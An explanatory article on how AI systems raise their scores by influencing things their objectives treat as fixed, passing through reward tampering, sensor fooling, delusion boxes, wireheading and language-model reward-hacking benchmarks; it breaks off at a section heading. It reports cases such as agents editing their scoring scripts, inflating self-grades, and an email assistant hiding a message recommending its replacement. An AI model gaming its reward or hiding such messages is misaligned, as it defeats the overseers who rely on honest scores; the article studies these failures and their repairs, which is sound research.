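# When an AI system can control what its objective assumes is fixed

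## What it means for an objective to take a variable as given

An exogeneity assumption is the belief that an AI system cannot influence something its objective depends on. The objective is whatever quantity training or planning maximises, such as a reward, a test score or a person's approval. Designers make these assumptions all the time but seldom write them down. For example, when a score comes from a camera, the designer usually assumes that the system can change the picture only by doing the task, and when it comes from a person, that the person's standards will stay fixed. If the assumption is false, the system can raise its score by changing what the designer assumed was fixed, and the task may go undone.

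### The parts of a training problem

Much of the thinking on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise total reward. Some tasks split into separate runs called episodes, such as plays of a game, and a reset returns the environment to a starting state before the next episode.

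*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a recycling robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it. The chapter has a table of every possible transition and its probability, from which one can compute the best policy.

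The table also limits what the robot can affect to its battery and the number of cans it picks up. No row lets it affect how many empty cans the office produces. A real robot that could empty a half-full can onto the carpet would have a source of reward that the table leaves out.

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They always place the computation of reward there, because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a convention for setting up a problem, and it does not stop a physical robot from reaching a physical counter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. The assumption holds for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but fails for one acting in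 the real world, where every specification has some physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in somebody's head.

### Exogenous and endogenous variables

A variable is exogenous if the agent's actions cannot affect it, and endogenous if they can. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, build this split into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They divide the state into an uncontrollable part, whose next value depends only on its own current value, and a controllable part, whose next value can depend on everything, including the action. One of their examples is a dam. If l is the water level, q the net natural inflow and a the amount the operator releases, then

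l(t+1) = l(t) + q(t) − a(t).

The operator's choice changes the level. The rain falls regardless.

Separating what an agent can control from what it can't makes learning easier, which helps explain why people do it. An agent that cannot influence the weather can learn about it by watching, without experimenting. For one of their algorithms, Maran and colleagues prove that the main term in the bound on regret (the reward lost while learning) grows only with the number of uncontrollable states. For the standard algorithm they compare it with, that term also grows with the number of controllable states and of actions. Their algorithm improves on the standard one by ignoring the agent's actions when it estimates how the uncontrollable part changes. If the designer has wrongly classed a variable as uncontrollable, the algorithm will therefore not detect the mistake, because it never compares how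 the variable changes under different actions.

In a footnote to their dam example, they acknowledge that net inflow is not strictly exogenous, because evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on the level, which the operator controls. They defend the assumption for reservoirs that have nearly vertical walls and lose little water to evaporation compared with the inflow from rivers. A reader can check both conditions for a given dam, and more designers could include a footnote like this.

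In other cases, whether a variable can reasonably be taken as given depends on scale. The same paper treats share prices as exogenous for a retail investor, which is reasonable for someone buying a few hundred shares and much less so for a fund that makes up a large part of a day's trading. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) treats customer demand as exogenous for a shop whose reward depends on its stock, its order and that demand. This is probably fine over a week, but over a year a shop that keeps running out may lose its customers, in which case its ordering policy has changed demand. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) addresses problems where the uncertain quantity depends on the decision, as demand does in the year-long case.

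In causal modelling, "exogenous" usually means outside the model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for unobserved background factors, such as a patient's DNA, and uses "endogenous" for the variables the model represents. Under that usage, rainfall can be endogenous simply because a model of a dam includes it, even though no operator can make it rain. When judging an objective, what matters is whether the agent can affect the variable, however the model classifies it.

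### What a wrong assumption does to the optimum

Write the objective as r(a, v), where a is the agent's action and v is the variable the designer treats as fixed. If v in fact depends on a, the effect of a small change in the action is

dr/da = ∂r/∂a + (∂r/∂v)(dv/da).

A designer who holds v constant expects only the first term, the effect of the action on the score with v fixed. The extra term is the product of how strongly the score responds to v and how strongly v responds to the action. If either is zero, the term disappears, so an exogeneity assumption can be false without doing harm. For example, the operator of a steep-walled dam does influence evaporation, but only negligibly.

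The formula doesn't require the agent to understand or intend anything. Trial-and-error training uses the rewards the agent receives, which already include the effect of its actions on v. Training can therefore adjust the policy in response to both terms, whether or not anyone wrote down the second. But a program that plans with a fixed model that treats v as a constant would omit the second term, just as its designer did.

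A small example shows how far the two views can diverge. An agent has 10 hours. It spends w of them working, which adds 1 point an hour to its score, and the rest influencing the grader, the program, model or person that turns its work into a score. The designer writes the score as w + v, where v is the grader's leniency, and takes v to be zero whatever the agent does. On that view the best policy is to work all 10 hours for 10 points. Suppose, though, that each hour spent on the grader raises v by 3. The score is then

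w + 3(10 − w) = 30 − 2w.

An extra hour of work adds 1 point directly and loses 3 through the grader, a net loss of 2, so the best policy is to do no work. The designer expected 10 points of work but gets none, and the score is 30.

The numbers need not be so lopsided. Suppose each hour spent influencing the grader adds k points. At k = 0.9, the agent still does best by working the full 10 hours, and nothing in its behaviour shows that the grader can be influenced. At k = 1.1, it does best by not working at all, and its score rises from 10 to 11. A designer would take that 10% rise for ordinary progress. The switch is less abrupt with diminishing returns. If g hours of influence add 4√g points in total, the agent does best by spending 4 hours on the grader and 6 on the work, for a score of 14.

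All of this assumes that the agent finds the better option. An agent that never tries to influence the grader will work its 10 hours and behave exactly as its designer predicted. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. An exogeneity assumption can therefore work well for one agent and fail for its successor, even if the environment and the objective stay the same.

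### Drawing the assumption

Causal influence diagrams are one way to write down such assumptions. A diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses square nodes for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utilities (the quantities the agent maximises) and round nodes for chance variables, meaning everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow runs into a decision and marks information the agent has when it chooses.

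The designer's diagram of the ten-hour example has a square for how the agent uses its time, circles for the work done and the grader's leniency, and a diamond for the score. Arrows run from the agent's use of time to the work, and from both the work and the leniency to the score. The true diagram has one more arrow, from the agent's use of time to the grader's leniency.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that when one of these diagrams has a single decision, an agent can have reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. The formal name for such a reason is an instrumental control incentive. The two halves of the path match the two factors in the extra gradient term: dv/da is zero if no path runs from the decision to v, and changes in v don't affect the score if no path runs from v to the utility.

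One example is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so the system would gain clicks if it could set those opinions, but the causal diagram has no arrow to them from the choice of posts. The opinions the user holds after reading the posts do lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the system can have a reason to influence them.

An arrow means only that an effect is possible, while a missing arrow means there is no effect. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. A hidden exogeneity assumption is a missing arrow. In the ten-hour example, the designer forgot the only route to the grader, so the path rule finds no incentive to influence the grader when applied to the designer's diagram. The theorem is sound, so the error comes from the diagram. Correcting the diagram still wouldn't show how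 bad the problem is, because the diagram is the same at k = 0.9, where the agent spends all 10 hours working, and at k = 3, where it spends them all on the grader.

### Influence, leakage and misdescription

An agent can score highly without doing its task in three ways, and only the first involves a false exogeneity assumption. In influence, the agent changes a variable that the designer took as given. In leakage, it has access to something it was not meant to see. In misdescription, the reward is a poor description of the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains a clear example of each. Researchers in digital evolution breed computer programs or simulated creatures by keeping the candidates that do best on a "fitness function", which serves as the reward.

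An example of influence comes from automated program repair. The fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files and treated as a fixed standard. After several generations, clearly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and without them the test gave perfect scores to it and other candidates.

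An experiment on learning in simulated animals shows leakage. The animals had to learn during their lives which items were food and which were poison, but the researchers happened to present the two in strict alternation. The networks that evolved ignored the items and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. They changed nothing in the experiment, but the designer's diagram lacked a dotted arrow carrying information into the decision. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

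Karl Sims's attempt in the 1990s to evolve creatures that could walk is an example of a misdescribed objective. Fitness was average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some with a somersault to carry them further. Falling gave them a high velocity over the ten seconds, which the simulator measured correctly, and they didn't tamper with anything.

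*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows that influence and leakage also need separate repairs, using agents that write machine-learning code. In the unprotected version of the benchmark, an agent could edit the script that computed its score and could read the held-out test data during training. Scripted attacks by both routes succeeded in every episode. Computing the score from a clean outside copy of the script stopped the tampering but not the leakage, blocking access to the test data did the reverse, and stopping both required both defences. Because the attacks were written to exploit these openings, the results are evidence about the defences, not about what agents tend to do. In runs without scripted attacks, agents using two open language models tried to alter the evaluation in about half the episodes and never tried to access the test data. That figure pools two agent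 set-ups and should not be generalised far beyond them.

The best-known example of a misdescribed objective comes from an agent OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) records that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

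The CoastRunners boat, often cited as the standard example of an AI system cheating its objective, does not involve a false exogeneity assumption. The targets were meant to be hit, they reappeared under the game's own rules, and the game counted the points correctly. A useful test is to imagine solving the designer's own model perfectly and check whether the bad policy appears. In CoastRunners it does, because circling in the lagoon scores higher than finishing the race under the actual rules, without any added arrow. In the ten-hour example, the perfect solution is 10 hours of honest work, and the bad policy appears only once somebody adds the missing arrow to the model.

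The boundary is not sharp. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching policies can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This definition covers every case above, and they regard reward tampering (gaining reward by influencing the process that produces it) as a special case. They call the line between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering, if the state description included its effects. One could then say that a designer who left the penalty out had described the task badly.

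That is logically correct, but the distinction still matters because the two problems need different repairs. Getting the boat to complete the course required changing what earned points, and moving the scoring program elsewhere would not have helped. The program-repair researchers could have kept their fitness function and put the target files where the candidates could not delete them.

### Where the examples come from

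Most of the famous cases reached a wide audience through catalogues of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome (many authors call it reward hacking). Krakovna and colleagues maintain the main catalogue, which began in 2018 with 30 examples merged from earlier lists and grew to about 60 by April 2020 as other researchers contributed. The definition of specification gaming covers influence, leakage and misdescription, so anyone looking for false exogeneity assumptions has to sort the entries first.

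Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to their field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They explain that most surprises of this kind are never published, and that researchers instead fix the bug, rerun the experiment and tell the story at conferences.

Neither collection can be used to estimate how often training runs produce odd behavior, because nobody recorded how many runs produced none. The count of odd cases is also unreliable. People submit what surprised or amused them, and an agent that raised its score by a tenth by quietly manipulating its grader might surprise no one. The main list's growth from 30 entries to 60 reflects how many people knew about the list as much as any change in agents' behavior.

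*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, lists what researchers must report for an exploit rate to be defensible: the unit being counted, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Some recent benchmarks meet much of that standard. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, logged every command and file access, and classified the exploits by fixed rules. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

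In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, two of which included a comparison. In one, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. The researchers counted how often it hid a message recommending a replacement email assistant, then subtracted how often it hid the same recommendation about a Slack assistant. Every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

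These rates come from environments that were built with loopholes. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment removed nearly 88 percent of the exploits, so the rates depend on both the model and its environment and do not transfer to a training run with different loopholes. The catalogues can still refute the assumption that an arrow is absent from a causal diagram. For example, a single run in which a candidate program deleted its target files shows that it could affect those files, however rarely that happens.

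## The camera and the circuit board: sensor readings the system could change

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand that learned to change what its camera showed without doing its task.

### The hand in front of the camera

The researchers wanted the hand to grasp an object. Instead of writing a reward function, they used a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to maximise the reward the network predicts. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at

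e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Suppose people can't tell a real grasp from an imitation and pick each half the time. The formula gives one half only when R₁ and R₂ are equal, so the reward model assigns both the same reward. Training will then tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand placed itself in the camera's line of sight to the object, which made it look as if it had taken hold. The designers had assumed that the picture would track the grasp whatever the policy did:

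action → grasp → picture → human choice → reward

But the hand's position also affects the picture, which opens a path that bypasses the grasp:

action → position of the hand → picture → human choice → reward

If the picture had depended only on the grasp, hovering in front of the object would have earned nothing, so this is a case of influence rather than a badly described task. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites the experiment as a case where an evaluator was deceived even though no human had designed the deception and the AI may not have been acting strategically.

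The designers responded by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. People could then see that the hand was not touching the object, so the imitation no longer received as much reward as a real grasp. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures. The hand could still affect the picture, so a policy that found an illusion the lines didn't expose could still have been rewarded for it. The raters had adequate standards but lacked information, which is only one of the ways human approval can go wrong as a training signal.

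### The circuit that became a radio

An older case comes from electronics. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal by itself. The target was 25 kHz. An evolutionary algorithm wired up ten transistors by setting programmable switches on a circuit board, and a computer scored each physical circuit by its output:

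fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|).

The amplitude is a, the average frequency is f, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady frequency. Layzell had first tried rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, but networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance. To get evolution started, he rewarded amplitude even when the output was just noise.

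Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. The printed tracks on the board served as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score.

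The experimenters designed the fitness test as if the PCs, the tracks and the electrical properties of the switches were irrelevant. Other circuits depended on other parts of the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground, and some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The experimenters had anticipated one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. They applied the frequency term only above 60 Hz so that the hum would not count as oscillation.

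Evolution tuned the circuit's sensitivity to the signal from the PCs but did not change the signal itself. Let u be the signal and c(a) the sensitivity of a circuit with wiring a, so that the signal contributes v = c(a)u to the reading. The wiring affects v, which is therefore endogenous, but not u, which is exogenous. This makes the case mainly one of using an unmodelled input, close to what the previous section called leakage. The distinction affects the repair. Turning off the PCs or shielding the board should have removed the radio signals, but in the camera case the robot hand itself blocked the view, so the designers couldn't remove it. The fitness function was also partly responsible, because it rewarded noise.

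Bird and Layzell were pleased with the result, which they saw as a device constructing its own sensor. They argue that this is practically impossible in simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the device. For the same reason, a simulated test can't reveal that an objective depends on something nobody put into the simulator.

### The delusion box

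In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an extreme version of the problem, in which a "delusion box" sits between an agent and its surroundings. Every observation passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to turn it into any other observation.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, which receives its reward as part of the observation, the analysis is short. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p. Ignoring the box is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

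p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work yields 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If it yields 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. An agent that already does well at its task may therefore need to be more certain before it switches.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to fabricate observations that satisfy the goal. Another gets utility from predicting its inputs, and it uses the box to make them predictable. The third seeks knowledge and does not use the box this way, because made-up inputs teach it nothing about the world outside the box. However, few people want a robot whose only aim is to learn. These are informal arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run, and they assume that the agent gives up nothing by using the box. They establish what such agents would prefer, but not how often real training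 produces this behaviour.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models something close to a delusion box. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They first proved that if an action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, and every honest action has an expected reward of at most r < 1, then that action is better than any honest one by at least 1 − r in every state. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded its answer, but its reward came from an external measure of quality.

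When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A control model that gave no grades and trained on the external measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20, so the task was hard even without an incentive to inflate grades. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined its reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so manipulating a measurement doesn't always mean abandoning the task.

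### Tampering with the reward function's input

Most agents have far less control over their inputs than a delusion box would give them. Everitt and colleagues define a more general problem, RF-input tampering (RF means reward function). It differs from editing the reward function, which can stay intact while the information it receives becomes false.

Tampering with a sensor means pushing the relation between its readings and the features that matter to the task outside the range the designer intended. When an agent holds a photograph up to a camera, the camera usually still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole hasn't changed, but the relation between the picture and the features that matter to the task has. Some change in that relation is acceptable, since a robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows.

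In one example, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It sees only four squares, and it can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to do this, because it needs the camera to find its way around. That reason disappears if only the reward function uses the camera.

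Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a similar environment called Tomato Watering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but stepping onto a bucket makes every plant look watered. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward, which counts the plants' true condition, of 3.41. GPT-4.1-mini scored 10.72 and 3.64, while one of two Qwen models scored 5.01 on both measures. The gaps are consistent with the models exploiting the bucket, though an observed reward of about 55 was possible, so they were far from exploiting it fully. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so some of the gap could come from agents that wandered onto the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would make models exploit the bucket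 more.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Everitt and colleagues examine two remedies that give the reward function more information than the latest reading. One is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the diamond grid, this history includes whether the agent visited the tile that makes fakes. If a fixed rule of behaviour reliably completes the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem, because it can reward the agent for following that rule. As they admit, anyone who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly. A useful reward function has to recognise success achieved in many different ways, which is harder.

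The other remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, bases reward on the agent's belief about the state of the world. Many agents plan with a predictive model that summarises the history so far in a "belief state" and uses it to forecast observations. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the raw picture. In the diamond grid, trying to add a fifth fake clears all the fakes away. A model therefore predicts observations better if it keeps track of the real diamonds behind the fake ones, and if reward depended on that belief, the agent would get none for fakes.

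This depends on several assumptions. The history must contain enough information to show whether the agent has done the task, and some possible future observation must reveal it. If an agent could cover its lens permanently, training a model only to predict the picture would do little to make it represent what was behind the cover. The reward function must also decode the belief state correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that are decoded wrongly. If the model keeps learning, its encoding may change. One model might encode 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9), so the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

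An agent that anticipates such changes may have an incentive to preserve its current predictive model, even if that prevents it from learning a better one. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can be designed without this incentive if it plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. Their result requires a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. They present the result as theoretical and leave tests on practical learning systems for later work.

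Belief-based reward also needs the agent's model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but it is less convincing when the model is good enough to act on and slightly wrong about the one feature that determines the reward.

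### Goals about the world and goals about the signal

These remedies reflect the view that an agent's goal should concern the world. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person presses a reward button when they see one there. The designer intends putting an apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the reward, but a more capable system might also make a cheap fake apricot, take over the button, or alter the signal between the button and itself. All of these would count as success if the goal were the signal, but not if it were a real apricot on the plate.

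The designer can teach the goal only through signals. Suppose that early in training the system's actions are so limited that the reward signal appears exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. Every example then fits both "put an apricot on the plate" and "make the signal appear", so more examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two goals. They lead to different behavior only when the system gains new options. Adding a second sensor to detect interference with the first doesn't solve the problem, since a sufficiently capable system could interfere with that one too.

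Arbital describes two approaches. One is to use a causal model to identify the apricot as the hidden cause of the signals, and direct the system at that cause. The other is to label some fake routes to reward during training, then stop labelling and see whether the system avoids new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, comments there that the second approach might teach a system only to avoid tampering itself, so it might stop pursuing apricots if somebody else tampered with the button.

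*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned part of this into a test. In one of its four datasets, short Python programs put a "diamond" in a vault, then let a robber and a protector act on it. Three measurements check for a shiny object, a hard object and the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code forces the remaining two measurements to be positive. A detector learns from 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which have all three measurements wrongly positive. It never sees the true labels. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Because the researchers wrote the tampering by hand, the results measure how well tampering can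 be detected, not whether an agent would tamper.

A more limited approach is to correct the picture before scoring it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera frames against an instruction. The robot got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the wrong one more often. They compared this with training on two other rewards. One was based on the simulator's record of whether the robot had done the task. For the other, the "re-rendered" reward, they redrew each frame with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the result.

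| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) | Wrong-drawer failures on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |

Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. On the physical robot, it opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. Each figure in the last column comes from 120 trials, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between Robometer and the other two rewards is large.

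The camera worked properly, and the robot didn't block it. Robometer scored an accurate picture incorrectly, so this is not sensor tampering in the strict sense. The repair is still relevant because it makes an exogeneity assumption true by construction. Moving the wrong drawer can no longer change how that drawer appears in the picture the reward model receives. The repair relies on knowing where the objects are and which ones matter, which is easy in a simulator and harder elsewhere. It would not have caught the 2017 hand, because the instruction would have named the object, which had not moved, and the redrawn picture would still have shown the hand in front of it.

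## Resets, episode ends and opponents in training environments

A training environment has rules for when an episode ends, what a reset restores and how an opponent plays. Designers usually take these rules as given, as they do a sensor's accuracy.

### What an ending is worth

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 points for reaching a goal 20 steps away. Walking to the goal scores 10 − 20 = −10. If a pit two steps away also ends the episode, walking into it scores −2, so the agent does better by choosing the pit. The designer probably added the step penalty to make the agent hurry to the goal, but it has that effect here only if the goal is worth more than 18 points.

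A bonus for each step has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent receives 1 point per step, as simulated robots often do for staying upright, and the goal is still worth 10. Going straight to the goal takes 20 steps and gives 30 points. If the episode can last 1,000 steps, wandering and reaching the goal on the last step gives 1,010.

In both examples, the total is the task reward plus cN, where c is the bonus per step (negative for a charge) and N is the number of steps. If every episode had the same length, cN would be the same for every policy and would not affect which is best. If the agent can change N, the gradient has the extra term c(dN/da). A designer who adds a constant to every step and expects it to make no difference assumes that the agent cannot change the episode's length.

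Most algorithms treat a finished episode as an "absorbing state", which the agent never leaves and where it receives zero reward forever. Zero is better than a future of penalties and worse than a future of positive rewards, but this is easy to miss because zero looks neutral.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found the same bias in adversarial imitation learning algorithms, whose designers had not deliberately chosen a bonus or penalty for each step. In these algorithms, a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that resemble the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for every step. Another, log D, is never positive, so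 it acts as a penalty.

Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Under the positive reward, the step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.477, and the step back almost nothing, because the expert never takes it. Future rewards shrink by 1% per step. The two routes then earn

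expert: 0.3 + 0.99(0.477) ≈ 0.77

loop: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99²(0.3) + 0.99³(0.477) ≈ 1.06.

The loop earns more, even though the discriminator correctly classifies one of its steps as unlike the expert's. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much the sign of the reward alone affects performance. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent learned nothing from the expert and received the same positive reward at each step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this can therefore come partly from an unintended bonus for staying upright.

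Their correction is to learn what an ending is worth. They add the absorbing state to the training data, with a flag to mark it, and let the discriminator assign it a reward like any other state. If that reward is r_abs and γ is the discount factor (0.99 in the example), the return from the final step becomes

r(final step) + γ r_abs / (1 − γ).

If the expert's episodes end in success, the discriminator can learn to reward endings, and stalling loses its advantage. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, an agent with the correction learned the expert's behaviour quickly, while an agent without it failed completely. The method depends on an expert whose episodes show which endings are good. With a hand-written reward, the designer has to decide what each ending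 is worth.

### Endings that come from the clock

Many episodes end because time runs out. The agent can't influence the clock, but a learning algorithm can treat a time-out as an ending the agent caused. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two situations that need different corrections.

In one, the limit exists only for training. Researchers stop an episode after a few hundred steps so that the agent sees a variety of situations, but they want behaviour that would work indefinitely. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by "bootstrapping", which means adding the reward just received to the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending there is no future to add. The corrected target is

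y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise, including at a time-out,

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and v(s′) its estimated value. Consider a robot that earns 1 point per step and could hop forever. With γ = 0.99, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. At a time-out the correct target is 1 + 0.99(100) = 100, but an algorithm that treats the time-out as a fall uses a target of 1. With the correction, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

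When the time limit is part of the task, the correction is to tell the agent how much time remains. In one example with two states, the agent starts in a safe state and can jump to the other for 1 point, but it then loses 1 point on every further step and cannot get back. It should wait and jump on the last step. An agent that isn't told the remaining time cannot learn to do this, and its best policy is never to jump. In a 300-step version of Hopper, agents that were told the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. Without discounting, an agent that wasn't told the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

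To an agent that can't observe the time, time-outs look random, and their apparent frequency depends on its own behaviour. If it stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode, one in T of its steps from that state appears to end the episode, whereas if it always leaves at once, none do. This is the reverse of a false exogeneity assumption, because a quantity the designer fixed looks to the agent like one it can affect.

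Bootstrapping at a time-out is right only if the agent can't cause the interruption. Suppose a robot stops when its motors overheat, and the software records this as a time-out. The algorithm would credit the robot with the estimated value of continuing, so overheating would carry no penalty.

Large training runs for language models also have to classify why an attempt ended. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on software, terminal and office tasks. If an agent exceeds its budget of time, steps or text on a software or terminal task, the system checks the unfinished work and gives 80% of the reward it would normally receive. An agent that exceeds its budget on an office task gets no reward. If the infrastructure fails, the system leaves the attempt out of training so that a faulty server doesn't count against the model.

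Leaving out attempts whose server failed is fair if the agent cannot cause the failure. Suppose it can, and 2 of 8 attempts at a task succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The training method compares each attempt with the average of the other seven, so each unsuccessful attempt scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, and training makes that behaviour less likely. An unsuccessful attempt that crashed its server would be left out and avoid this penalty. Zhang and colleagues do not report any such case, but the rule assumes that the agent does not cause crashes.

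### Dying to replay a level

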